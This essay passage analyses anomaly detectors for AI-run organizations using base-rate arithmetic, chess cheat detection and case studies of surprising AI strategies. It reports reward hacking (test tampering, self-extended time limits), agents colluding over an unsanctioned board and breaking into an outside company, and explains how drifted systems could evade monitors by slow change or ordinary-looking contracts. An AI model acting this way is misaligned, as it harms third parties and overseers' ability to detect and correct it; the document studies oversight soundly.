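A detector can penalize competence even when no one makes a mistake, as a worked example shows. The example's rates are invented because nobody has measured them for AI-run organizations.

Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 AI-run organizations and 10 of them have drifted. The detector catches 80% of those, so it raises 8 correct flags. It flags 5% of loyal organizations with conventional strategies and 60% of loyal organizations with novel ones. If n is the share of loyal organizations with novel strategies, the detector flags this share of all loyal organizations:

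f = (1 − n) × 5% + n × 60%

| | A tenth of loyal organizations are novel | Half are novel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 8 | 8 |
| Flags on loyal conventional organizations | 45 of 891 | 25 of 495 |
| Flags on loyal novel organizations | 59 of 99 | 297 of 495 |
| Precision | 7.1% | 2.4% |

Precision falls by about two thirds from the first case to the second only because loyal organizations have become more inventive. The detector and the number of drifted organizations stay the same. If AI systems keep improving while the baseline remains a record of human management, a detector could lose its value in this way without anyone altering it.

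A flag is also weaker evidence of drift in a novel organization than in a conventional one. Suppose 1% of organizations in each group have drifted, and the detector catches 80% of them. A flagged conventional organization then has about a 14% chance of having drifted, while a flagged novel one has a 1.3% chance, barely above the base rate. The freight company's owners would therefore learn almost nothing from a flag on the sale of the depots.

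The base rate of drift matters at least as much as the detector. If 100 of the 1,000 organizations had drifted and a tenth of the loyal ones had novel strategies, 46% of flags would be correct, which would justify a serious response to every flag. Nobody knows the base rate for AI-run organizations. It may also change abruptly, because organizations that run on copies of one model could all drift for the same reason.

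### When stopping a flagged organization pays

Low precision doesn't by itself make stopping a flagged organization a mistake. Let p be the precision, L the loss from leaving a drifted organization alone and W the cost of wrongly stopping a loyal one. Stopping pays on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × W

or equivalently if L / W > (1 − p) / p. The right-hand side is the number of false flags for each correct one. That is about 13 when a tenth of the loyal organizations are novel (104 false flags to 8 correct ones) and about 40 when half are (322 to 8). If wrongly blocking the sale of the depots costs the freight company $2 million, the owners should block it on the strength of a flag only if undetected drift would cost more than about $26 million in the first case or $80 million in the second.

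Those figures treat all wrongful stops as equally harmful, but a novel strategy may be worth more than a conventional one. If stopping a loyal organization with a novel strategy does five times as much harm as stopping a loyal conventional one, the threshold in the first case rises from 13 to about 43 times the harm of stopping the conventional one.

Some principals would still stop every flagged organization. For a government that runs a military unit with AI, undetected drift could easily be hundreds of times worse than a few idle weeks, so the government would be right to accept a detector that penalizes competence. A freight company's owners will seldom have so much more to lose from drift than from a pause.

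Reviewing a flagged organization costs less than stopping it. Suppose missed drift costs $10 million and a review costs $50,000. At a precision of 7.1%, a review saves about $660,000 on average, net of its cost, and even at 2.4% it saves about $190,000. But these savings depend on reviewers being able to tell drift from a good strategy they don't understand. If they can't, the review only delays the choice between stopping the organization and leaving it alone.

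### If drifted organizations look ordinary

The example has so far assumed that drifted organizations stand out. Suppose instead that they look like conventional loyal ones, so the detector flags only 5% of them. On average, it then raises 0.5 correct flags and 104 false ones. Precision is about 0.5%, below the 1% base rate. A flagged organization is now less likely to have drifted than one picked at random, so a regulator that concentrated on flagged organizations would do worse than one that chose organizations at random.

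A flag is evidence of drift only if the detector flags drifted organizations more often than loyal ones. In the example, it must flag more than 10.5% of drifted organizations if a tenth of the loyal ones are novel, and more than 32.5% if half are.

Drifted organizations could look ordinary by accident or on purpose. An AI system trying to make itself hard to replace might put the necessary terms into storage contracts that otherwise resemble thousands of others. Narayanan and Nagaraj list deliberate evasion as an open problem, because someone who knows the baseline could steer an agent toward harmful conduct while keeping D below the threshold. A loyal system doesn't have this reason to hide unusual behavior, so over time a detector that the AI systems understand may mostly flag the loyal ones.

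### Chess players who play too well

Chess officials already treat unusually strong play as grounds for suspicion. Chess programs, called engines, play far better than any human, so a player who secretly receives an engine's moves will play better than their rating predicts. Ratings are based on past results and use the Elo scale, on which a modest tournament player is rated about 1400 and the best in the world over 2800.

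The computer scientist Kenneth Regan devised the detection method used by the International Chess Federation (FIDE) and describes it for tournament officials in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (2025). A quick screening test compares each player's moves with an engine's. A player rated about 2100 chooses the engine's top-ranked move roughly 50% of the time, and the rate rises only from 39% to 61% between ratings of 1400 and 2800. The test converts each result to a scale with an expected score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5.

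A score of 65 occurs naturally about once in 750 results, so officials at a very large chess event should expect one or two from honest players. Scores above 70 occur naturally about once in 30,000 results, but players produce nearly 100,000 results a year in prize events, so a few of these should be expected too. Regan once found a score of 75 from a player rated in the 1400s who had taken only 4 points from 9 games. Likewise, the more organizations a regulator monitors, the more often chance alone will produce an alarming score.

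Only a slower second test can support a judgment. It estimates, for every position in the player's games, the chance r that an honest player of that rating would find the engine's favorite move. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the resulting score as

z = (M − Σr) / √Σr(1 − r)

where M is the number of times the player chose that move and Σ means adding up over all positions. If a player faces 100 positions with r = 0.5, the expected number of matches is 50 and the denominator is 5, so 70 matches give a z of 4. Regan reports that the full test most often lowers the suspicion, because the player turns out to have faced positions in which good moves were easier to find than usual.

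FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) use a z-score that compares a player's performance with a model of honest play. They presume that the player has cheated if z is above 4.25 online or 5.00 in person, and the player then has to prove their innocence. Honest play would exceed those values in about one in 100,000 and one in 3.5 million cases, respectively. A z of 2.50 can support a case that also rests on other evidence. But FIDE rejects as unfounded any complaint based only on the assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating.

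The thresholds reflect how common cheating is. Regan estimates that about one player in 10,000 cheats in person and about one in 50 cheats online. FIDE puts the odds that an online player who reaches a score of 4.25 is cheating at about 1,000 to 1. If only one player in 10,000 cheated, the odds at the same score would be about 9 to 1, even if the test caught every cheater.

Ignoring the base rate leads to the prosecutor's fallacy. In November 2023 the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik insinuated that Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time US champion, might have cheated, because Nakamura had scored 45.5 points in 46 fast online games. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (2024) points out that Kramnik had asked how likely an honest player was to have such a streak, when he should have asked how likely a player with such a streak was to be honest. It estimates a 99.6% chance that such a player is honest,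 though any such estimate depends on how common one assumes cheating to be.

A critic argued that Regan's method is biased against anyone talented and improving, such as the young Magnus Carlsen. Regan replied that he accounts for this by allowing a margin and using the player's rating after the event, which already reflects their good results. His own games as a youth had the third-highest rate of matches with the engine in the history of the Lone Pine tournaments, but they contained so many forced moves that the model predicted nearly as many matches for an ordinary master.

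The pandemic made the critic's problem much worse. It almost entirely froze official ratings for 15 months, according to *Pandemic Lag* (2021), while young players kept improving. In Krunic's *Interview with Ken Regan* (2024), Regan says some gained 500 to 1,000 points of real strength while their official ratings stayed low, and he has had to correct for the difference. An honest teenager who had studied hard for a year would have looked like a cheat when measured against a frozen rating.

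Chess therefore shows that officials can draw fair conclusions from unusually strong play, but under conditions that an AI-run company does not meet. Regan can learn what honest play looks like from hundreds of thousands of games, and even 50 games by one player give him about 1,500 moves to examine, while the freight company sells its best depots only once. A more basic difference is that superhuman play is suspicious in chess because no honest human can produce it, whereas the owners of an AI-run company are paying for superhuman management. Regan's test would flag an engine that openly entered a tournament with a human rating, even though it was playing as its makers intended.

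### Keeping the baseline current

The frozen ratings suggest updating the baseline as the AI systems improve. Naagarajan and Streif tried this on a small scale by changing a setting so that their airline agent chose its words more randomly. With the old baseline, the AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793. A new baseline made from the changed agent's own successes brought it back to 0.814. The drop was small to begin with, since the model and the job stayed the same. A company that replaced its planning system would depart much further from its old record.

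*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) goes further and updates the baseline continuously. The system tracks scores for capability, robustness, safety, human trust and economic impact. For each, the new baseline is a quarter of the latest score plus three quarters of the previous baseline. In simulations, the full system cut the false positive rate from 4.5% with fixed thresholds to 0.9% and detected goal changes in less than half the time. But it flags sudden departures from the baseline in either direction, so a loyal AI that abruptly became much more efficient could also trigger it.

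Continuous updating can also miss slow change. If a score moves by the same amount at each update, the gap between it and a baseline calculated this way settles at three times that amount. Suppose the monitor flags a gap of 3 points and a company's conduct moves 0.9 points at each monthly update. The gap settles at 2.7 points, so the monitor never flags the company, even though its conduct has moved 108 points after ten years. Shukla's monitor does catch faster gradual changes, finding 90% of them in simulation at a false positive rate of 10%. But an AI system could change more slowly than that, either deliberately or through a series of small errors. Owners can guard against this by also keeping the original baseline, but comparing against it would also flag a company that had spent ten years improving.

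The new baseline may also contain faults from the start. When Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to the record of successes, their activation monitor performed almost as well, even when failures made up 30% of the record. They explain that a failing agent behaves normally until it gives up, so most of the steps it adds to the record are harmless. That reasoning would not apply to drift that affected every decision.

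Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent whenever its underlying model changes, discard the old baseline and approve a new one before the agent returns. This prevents silent updating, but people have to read at least a tenth of the new samples and mark the reasoning as acceptable. If they can't follow the new model's reasoning, they again face the problem the monitor was supposed to avoid.

### Comparing AI systems with their peers

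Owners could also replace the human baseline with the choices of other strong AI systems. This would work for AlphaGo's move 37, which looked strange by human standards but is ordinary by the standards of modern Go programs. Suppose this change means the detector flags 10% of loyal novel organizations instead of 60%. Precision then rises from 7.1% to about 13% if a tenth of the loyal organizations are novel, and from 2.4% to about 10% if half are.

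The improvement depends on the peers being loyal, or at least disloyal in different ways. If they come from the same developer and have picked up the same unwanted goal, drift will look normal to all of them. If this reduced the share of drifted organizations the detector catches from 80% to 20%, precision in the first case would drop to 3.5%, lower than with the human baseline.

Strong systems may also disagree for innocent reasons. Regan notes that chess engines agree much less about engines' games than about human games. Disagreement is probably even more likely in business, where several quite different plans may all make money. Comparing a system's choice with its peers' choices is therefore more useful to owners when the peers would have done the same. Even agreement is better evidence of whether the plan is wise than of whose interests it serves.

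### Looking for disloyal acts instead of strange ones

A detector can avoid penalizing unusual strategies if it ignores strategy and looks for acts that a loyal organization has little reason to commit, such as opening files without permission, sending the owners false reports or disabling the accounting controls. Suppose 10 of 1,000 organizations have drifted, and such a detector catches only half of them but flags just 1% of the loyal ones, whether or not their strategies are novel. It raises 5 correct flags and about 10 false ones, a precision of 34%. Stopping a flagged organization is then worthwhile if missing a drifted one does more than about twice as much harm as wrongly stopping a loyal one, and this threshold does not rise as loyal organizations become more inventive.

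Detectors that look only at behavior can flag harmless activity, as a study of a different detection problem suggests. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests ways to find AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. These agents typically keep a connection open to a remote service and run commands, but so does plenty of ordinary software. The study therefore gave some test agents a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a non-AI service. Two rules based on behavior alone flagged every twin. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged none of them and still found each of the 12 test agents in most of its runs. The test was small and used one computer, but a good plan to sell the depots can resemble a disloyal one in much the same way. Owners would have to tell them apart by facts such as who controls the buyer.

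Turk and Polson make a similar change in chess. A cheater can keep the total number of engine moves ordinary by playing worse in easy positions, and Regan's z cannot detect this because it only adds up matches. Their test uses the timing of good moves. They assume that an honest player's moves get worse when positions get harder, whereas a cheater who consults an engine plays unusually well just after a hard position appears. In simulations, the test flagged none of 400 honest matches and did not flag play as accurate as Carlsen's. It caught 98% of blatant cheats but only 46% of moderate ones within 60 games, and almost none of the subtle ones. Turk and Polson built the pattern their test detects into the simulated cheats, so real ones may be harder to catch. The design is still closer to what owners need, because it tests for signs of misconduct rather than for strength.

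The misconduct has to be described concretely. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) compares requests to a coding assistant with written examples of good practice and of known faults, such as claiming that the user had agreed to something when they had not. When the examples were general maxims like "simplicity over cleverness", the system scored 0.51 on the same scale as AUROC, no better than guessing. Rewriting them as specific actions raised the score to 0.79, and a later version reached 0.83 on real sessions. The system scores the user's requests rather than the assistant's conduct, so it is only loosely comparable to a drift detector. But the results suggest that telling a detector to look for "disloyalty" would achieve little, and that a list of specific acts might be much more effective.

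Owners can list only the acts they have thought of, and a capable system may find a way to serve itself that breaks none of their rules. The storage contracts that make the present AI systems expensive to replace would be an example, since they involve no false reports or forbidden files. A distance-based detector might flag those contracts if their terms were unusual enough, so owners have some reason to run both kinds of detector. They could stop a transaction at once if they find evidence of a disloyal act, and look more closely at one that is merely unusual.

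## Whether surprising AI strategies usually turn out to be good

Owners examining an unusual transaction would like to know how often surprising AI strategies prove sound. They could reasonably let the depot sale proceed if nine in ten did, but should stop it if nine in ten proved faulty. People who argue for trust usually cite move 37, but AI systems have surprised experts many times since, with very different results.

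### Surprises that proved sound

In 2017 Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players hide their cards and may bet everything they have. Dharna and colleagues quote Brown's account of how it played. People usually size a bet by the pot, so with $100 in the pot they might bet $25 to $100, or $150 if they feel adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Strong players had long ignored such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players, who bet everything for no reason. But Libratus overbet at the right moments and with the right balance of hands, so a professional holding the second-best possible hand might spend five minutes wondering whether Libratus had the best one. The professionals lost even though Brown's team gave them a log each evening of every hand Libratus had held that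 day. Overbets are now much more popular in high-stakes poker.

An overbet by the poker AI Libratus looks the same as a beginner's. They differ in the range of hands each player bets this way, which a single bet doesn't reveal. An anomaly detector with a baseline of expert play would have flagged Libratus's overbets just as it would a beginner's.

Diplomacy is a board game in which players command European powers before the First World War, and in the variant called Gunboat they may not talk to each other. In 2022 Meta AI introduced Diplodocus, a program that plays Gunboat at a superhuman level. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related program, described its play to Dharna and colleagues. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built fleets and used them to attack Scandinavia. Fleets are of little use in defence, so this left Germany's western border open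 to France. In one game as England, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland, so it could not build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in an extremely strong position.

The naval opening got very good results, but partly because most French players thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat and left it alone. It might do worse against players who had studied it. Overbetting has held up under such study, since professionals now understand it and use it themselves.

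Stories like these leave out the unusual moves that failed. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, avoided this problem by examining 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move the player chose and after the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality of a move is

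quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. The researchers called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence that no earlier game in their database contained.

Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on average. Afterward, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, so novel moves were still worse on average, but by only 0.09. Quality also rose among moves that differed from KataGo's choices, so the players were not just memorizing its moves. The study doesn't prove that AI caused the change, and it judges human moves by one program's estimates. But it covers failures as well as successes, and it shows that novelty was a mild warning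 sign in professional Go for decades, then almost stopped being one within a few years.

### Surprises that were errors

Three days after move 37, AlphaGo surprised its audience again, this time by playing badly. It had won the first three games against Lee Sedol and was ahead in the fourth when Lee played move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand, the same as for move 37, and its reply was a mistake. According to Hassabis, who posted updates during the game, AlphaGo's value network still estimated a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and the estimate did not drop sharply until about move 87. AlphaGo then played a string of poor moves and eventually resigned.

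Spectators who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's strange moves would have been wrong to trust these. AlphaGo's own estimate of its chances of winning would not have helped them at first, because it stayed high for several moves after AlphaGo had damaged its position.

That weakness appeared by chance in a single game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, deliberately searched for one in KataGo. They trained an attacking program by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo and learn from its own moves. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, they produced attackers that beat it more than 97% of the time, at settings where KataGo plays far better than any human.

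The attackers play Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Their best trick is to get KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it can no longer save the stones. Human experts studied the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Letting KataGo search more positions before each move made the attack less effective, but the attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

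It isn't always safe to assume that a much stronger player's apparent mistakes have hidden merit. The Go program KataGo plays at a superhuman level but can misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. An amateur who knows about this weakness can be right that KataGo is about to lose such a group.

Defenders have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers got past all of them:

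- KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but after the researchers retrained that attacker, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, it won 92% of games.
- The researchers alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker then won 81% of games against the final defender at a moderate search setting, with less than 5% of the defender's training.
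- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network. It fell for the ring as well.

The nine-round defender did become harder to beat when it searched longer. But most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, which people easily learn to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never reach the positions it misjudges. An AI-run company with ten profitable years could have a similar weakness that no competitor has yet had reason to look for.

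General-purpose models make elementary errors too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The questions were grouped into sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average chance of answering all four variants correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in total, was 85.8%. For Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked ninth, the figures were 93.4% and 73.7%.

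Repeating a question would hardly have helped to catch mistakes by the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, because it nearly always failed again on questions it had got wrong. It was right on 97.8% of single tries, and it was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions.

The exam probably makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing it. Human testers also made mistakes, answering the original question in each group correctly about 91% of the time. For owners, it matters more that people and models make different mistakes. People did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse, and misreading images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Owners who judge a system by human standards may therefore check its reasoning carefully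 but not check whether it read the chart correctly.

### Surprises that served the wrong end

In February 2025 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites programs for Nvidia's graphics chips to make them faster. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on common operations. Outside programmers soon found that some of the new code did not do the computation it was supposed to do. One program with a reported 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the original when a user ran it. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the testing software that let some programs avoid the check for correct answers, and it withdrew the affected claims.

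Dharna and colleagues describe similar behavior in other systems. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs to solve mathematical problems, produced a program that found where the testing software stored the correct answer and changed it to something easier. The AI Scientist, an earlier Sakana system that runs its own experiments, hit a two-hour time limit and edited the code to extend it to four hours. In each case, as in the MONA experiments, it was easier to get an impressive score by interfering with the test than by doing the task.

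An organization can also go wrong without anyone tampering with a test. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal for a client. Each of these tasks drew on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, and the real case involved Countrywide Financial, a lender that had allegedly pursued profits through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks required working software. One program chose news articles to attract as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis,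 a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on average than single agents at the business goal and worse on ethics. For the proposals, ethics meant following the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software, it meant recommending less misinformation and missing fewer sepsis cases. Single agents refused more of the proposals, but about 78% of the difference in ethics remained after excluding refusals. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written each one gave the single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 and the teams 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1.

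Judging from the transcripts, the division of labour seems to have been largely responsible. An agent that had to consider a whole proposal usually thought about who might be harmed, while one whose only job was to project revenue did not. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one agent devised a plan that maximized misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second had designed a more balanced method but approved the plan without comment. Dividing the work also let the teams explore more approaches, and in the sepsis task they found most of the cheapest policies, which also missed the most cases.

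The result depends heavily on the model. When the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but it did not shrink in the news task. The two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. All these models are now old, and the researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the study does not show how often AI-run companies would behave this way. Still, owners who looked only at business results could have preferred the team because of the plans most likely to get them sued.

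The most alarming case began as a security test. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, although a coordinated attack on an outside company might suggest sabotage or an attempt to escape. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

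This was reward hacking on a very large scale, and it harmed a company that had no part in the test. The agents' coordination was impressive, but nobody at OpenAI wanted the result. A monitor would have been right to flag the message board as unusual, even if it could not explain what the agents were trying to do.

### Good on average, but too risky for the owners

Zijlstra thinks experienced Diplomacy players, himself included, could probably improve their average results by copying Diplodocus's German opening. He still won't play it, because it stakes everything on France staying friendly. He told Dharna and colleagues, "I hate the idea that I could be throwing away a game" that he would otherwise do well in. Instead, he has adopted a milder version in which he seeks an early alliance with France and, when attacked, moves toward areas that are easy to defend rather than protecting his home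 territory at all costs.

He can explain why the strategy works and when it fails. He is reluctant because he cares about consistent results, while Diplodocus learned to maximize its average result. Training for the highest average rewards a safety margin only if the margin improves that average.

The freight company's owners could face the same mismatch. Suppose the company is worth $20 million and could either keep its depots and earn a certain $10 million over the next few years, or sell them for a 60% chance of gaining $30 million and a 40% chance of losing $15 million. The sale is worth more on average, since

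0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 15 = $12 million

AI systems that maximize expected profit will therefore sell. But if the company makes the same kind of bet twice in a row, it has a 16% chance of losing both times and going bankrupt.

Economists often describe cautious owners by assuming that they value wealth by its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same to them. For such owners, the bet is worth as much as having a certain amount w, where

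ln w = 0.6 × ln 50 + 0.4 × ln 5

This gives a w of about $19.9 million, slightly less than the company is already worth. The owners would rather do nothing than make the bet, and they would much rather keep the depots and have $30 million. The systems have made no error and are not serving anyone else's interests. They have pursued average profit, but the owners never told them how much risk was acceptable.

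A fusion experiment provides an example of such an omission in a machine. Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold superheated gas in place inside a reactor. An early version kept the gas stable for two seconds, which astonished the physicists. It did so partly by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the researchers never to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break the reactor. The researchers removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it, and the new version worked without the strain.

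The risk of a strategy also depends on who carries it out. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since AlphaGo, professionals have left more of these connections unresolved, as strong programs do, although the trend began around 2008. But human players make more errors as unsettled fights accumulate, while the tournament programs in the study kept their error rates low. A plan that is reasonably safe when AI systems carry it out may become dangerous if worried owners remove the systems halfway through and try to finish it themselves.

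Owners can deal with this mismatch more easily than with the other problems, because they can ask how much a plan could lose, and how likely that is, without understanding the plan. They still need an honest and accurate answer. But they can limit losses in advance, or do as Zijlstra did and try a smaller version, such as selling two depots instead of all of them.

### Why the anecdotes give no base rate

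Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, 16 of them documented for the first time. Four are in their chapter on superhuman performance and twelve in their chapter on reward hacking. It would be a mistake to conclude that surprising strategies are three times as likely to be cheating as brilliant. The ratio in a collection depends on what happened and also on which stories people tell:

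collected ratio = true ratio × (chance that a hack gets into the collection / chance that a good surprise does)

A boat that drives in circles to collect points makes a better story than a slightly improved route, so hacks are probably more likely than good surprises to be included in the collection. The collection's three-to-one ratio of hacks to good surprises would match the real ratio only if both were equally likely to be included. If hacks were 30 times as likely to be included, good surprises would outnumber hacks ten to one among all surprising strategies.

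Plain errors are probably even more underrepresented. A researcher whose program makes a strange move and loses usually fixes the bug and forgets about it. The collection has no category for surprises that were simply mistakes, although these may be the most common kind. Dharna and colleagues also left out most tests designed to provoke bad behavior, which makes the collection more natural but doesn't make it more representative.

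Most of the other evidence has a similar bias. Wang and colleagues trained programs specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses, and METR investigated the OpenAI agents because the agents had already done something alarming. Only Shin and colleagues counted both good and bad surprises, but they counted moves made by humans. The trials of AI-run businesses reported both failures and successes, but few of the managers were good enough to come up with a brilliant strategy that surprised people.

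Nobody knows what share of surprising AI strategies are good, and the share surely differs between a Go program and a company. Owners who would accept the risk only if at least 80% of surprising plans were good cannot use famous examples to determine whether that many are.

### What the good cases had in common

The cases are more useful for showing which conditions favor a good outcome. The two that stand out are that the stated goal covered what people cared about and that something outside the system's control determined whether the system had succeeded.

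| System | What the stated goal left out | What decided success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Nothing important | Chips won from professionals | Sound strategy |
| KataGo | Nothing important | The rules of Go | Superhuman play with a blind spot |
| Diplodocus | How much risk to take | Games against other players | Good average, high risk |
| Fusion controller | Strain on the machine | A real reactor | Stable gas, but at a risk to the reactor |
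| Teams using Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethical limits | Outside graders and tests | More profit, less ethical |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Nothing important | A test it could exploit | Partly false speed-ups |
| OpenAI agents | Limits on how to succeed | A scorer they tried to fool | Cheating and a break-in |

Libratus had to win chips from people who were trying to stop it, and it had no way to alter the count. The AI CUDA Engineer also had a clear goal, fast code that gives correct answers, but its programs could avoid the check on the answers. The fusion controller could not fake its result, because the gas either stayed in place or didn't, but its goal did not include limiting wear on the reactor. A complete goal and a reliable check both matter, because a system can get around the check or do damage that the goal doesn't count.

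A comparison of seven hand-picked cases is weak evidence, especially as games differ from business in many other ways. Cases in which researchers changed one condition and kept the rest the same are more convincing. The fusion controller stopped straining the reactor once its designers ruled out using the coils that caused the strain. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model learned to add comments attributing impressive skills to trivial code, and the second repeated them in its labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments, so that the second model had to judge the code itself.

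A system can meet both conditions and still choose a bad strategy. KataGo met them and still lost its ring-shaped groups of stones. But KataGo did not control the score, so the error showed up as a lost game and its developer could start working on a repair. A system that controls its own score can hide errors as easily as it can hide theft.

The plan to sell the depots meets neither condition. The owners have never settled how much they are willing to lose or whether they want to remain in freight, and they would judge the sale by forecasts and accounts that the AI systems produce. They can improve on this without understanding cold storage, by writing down which losses they would not accept from the sale and hiring someone other than the AI systems to keep the accounts.

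## Checking a strategy by its results

The freight company's owners can judge the plan by whether it makes money, provided someone other than the AI keeps the accounts. This takes no knowledge of cold storage, but by the time the results are in, the depots belong to another company. The owners would prefer a check that works before the sale, or at least before everything depends on the plan. Mathematicians have such a check, and they can use it without following the reasoning.

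### A proof that nobody had digested

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. It was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, with no paper to explain them. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages. A day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct.

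They could do this because a computer can check a formal proof. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the check is exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final check by testing whether the rules permit each step. The test doesn't depend on why anyone took the step or where the argument is going. A mathematician who wants to rely on 17 million lines of code therefore needs to trust only the kernel and the statement that the code proves.

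Either can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example of a faulty statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version makes the same claim about Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person has to notice this mistake. Buzzard also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code in October, and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

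The kernel failed in July 2026, when Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Ramana Kumar had used AI help to produce the proof, which exploited a bug. In an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers say they fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report that isolated it. According to a release note from Lean (2026), a separate checking program did not share the bug, but someone could have written a false proof that exploited different bugs in both programs.

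The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the communities guarded against both problems. They compared Alpöge's theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them.

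A proof that people could read fared worse. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo appeared at about the same time, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Being able to follow an argument does not guarantee that it is right.

Some mathematicians are still uneasy about results they know only through Lean. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman believes such results but calls his belief "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not convinced himself by studying them. He is right, but this authority is unusually easy to test, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

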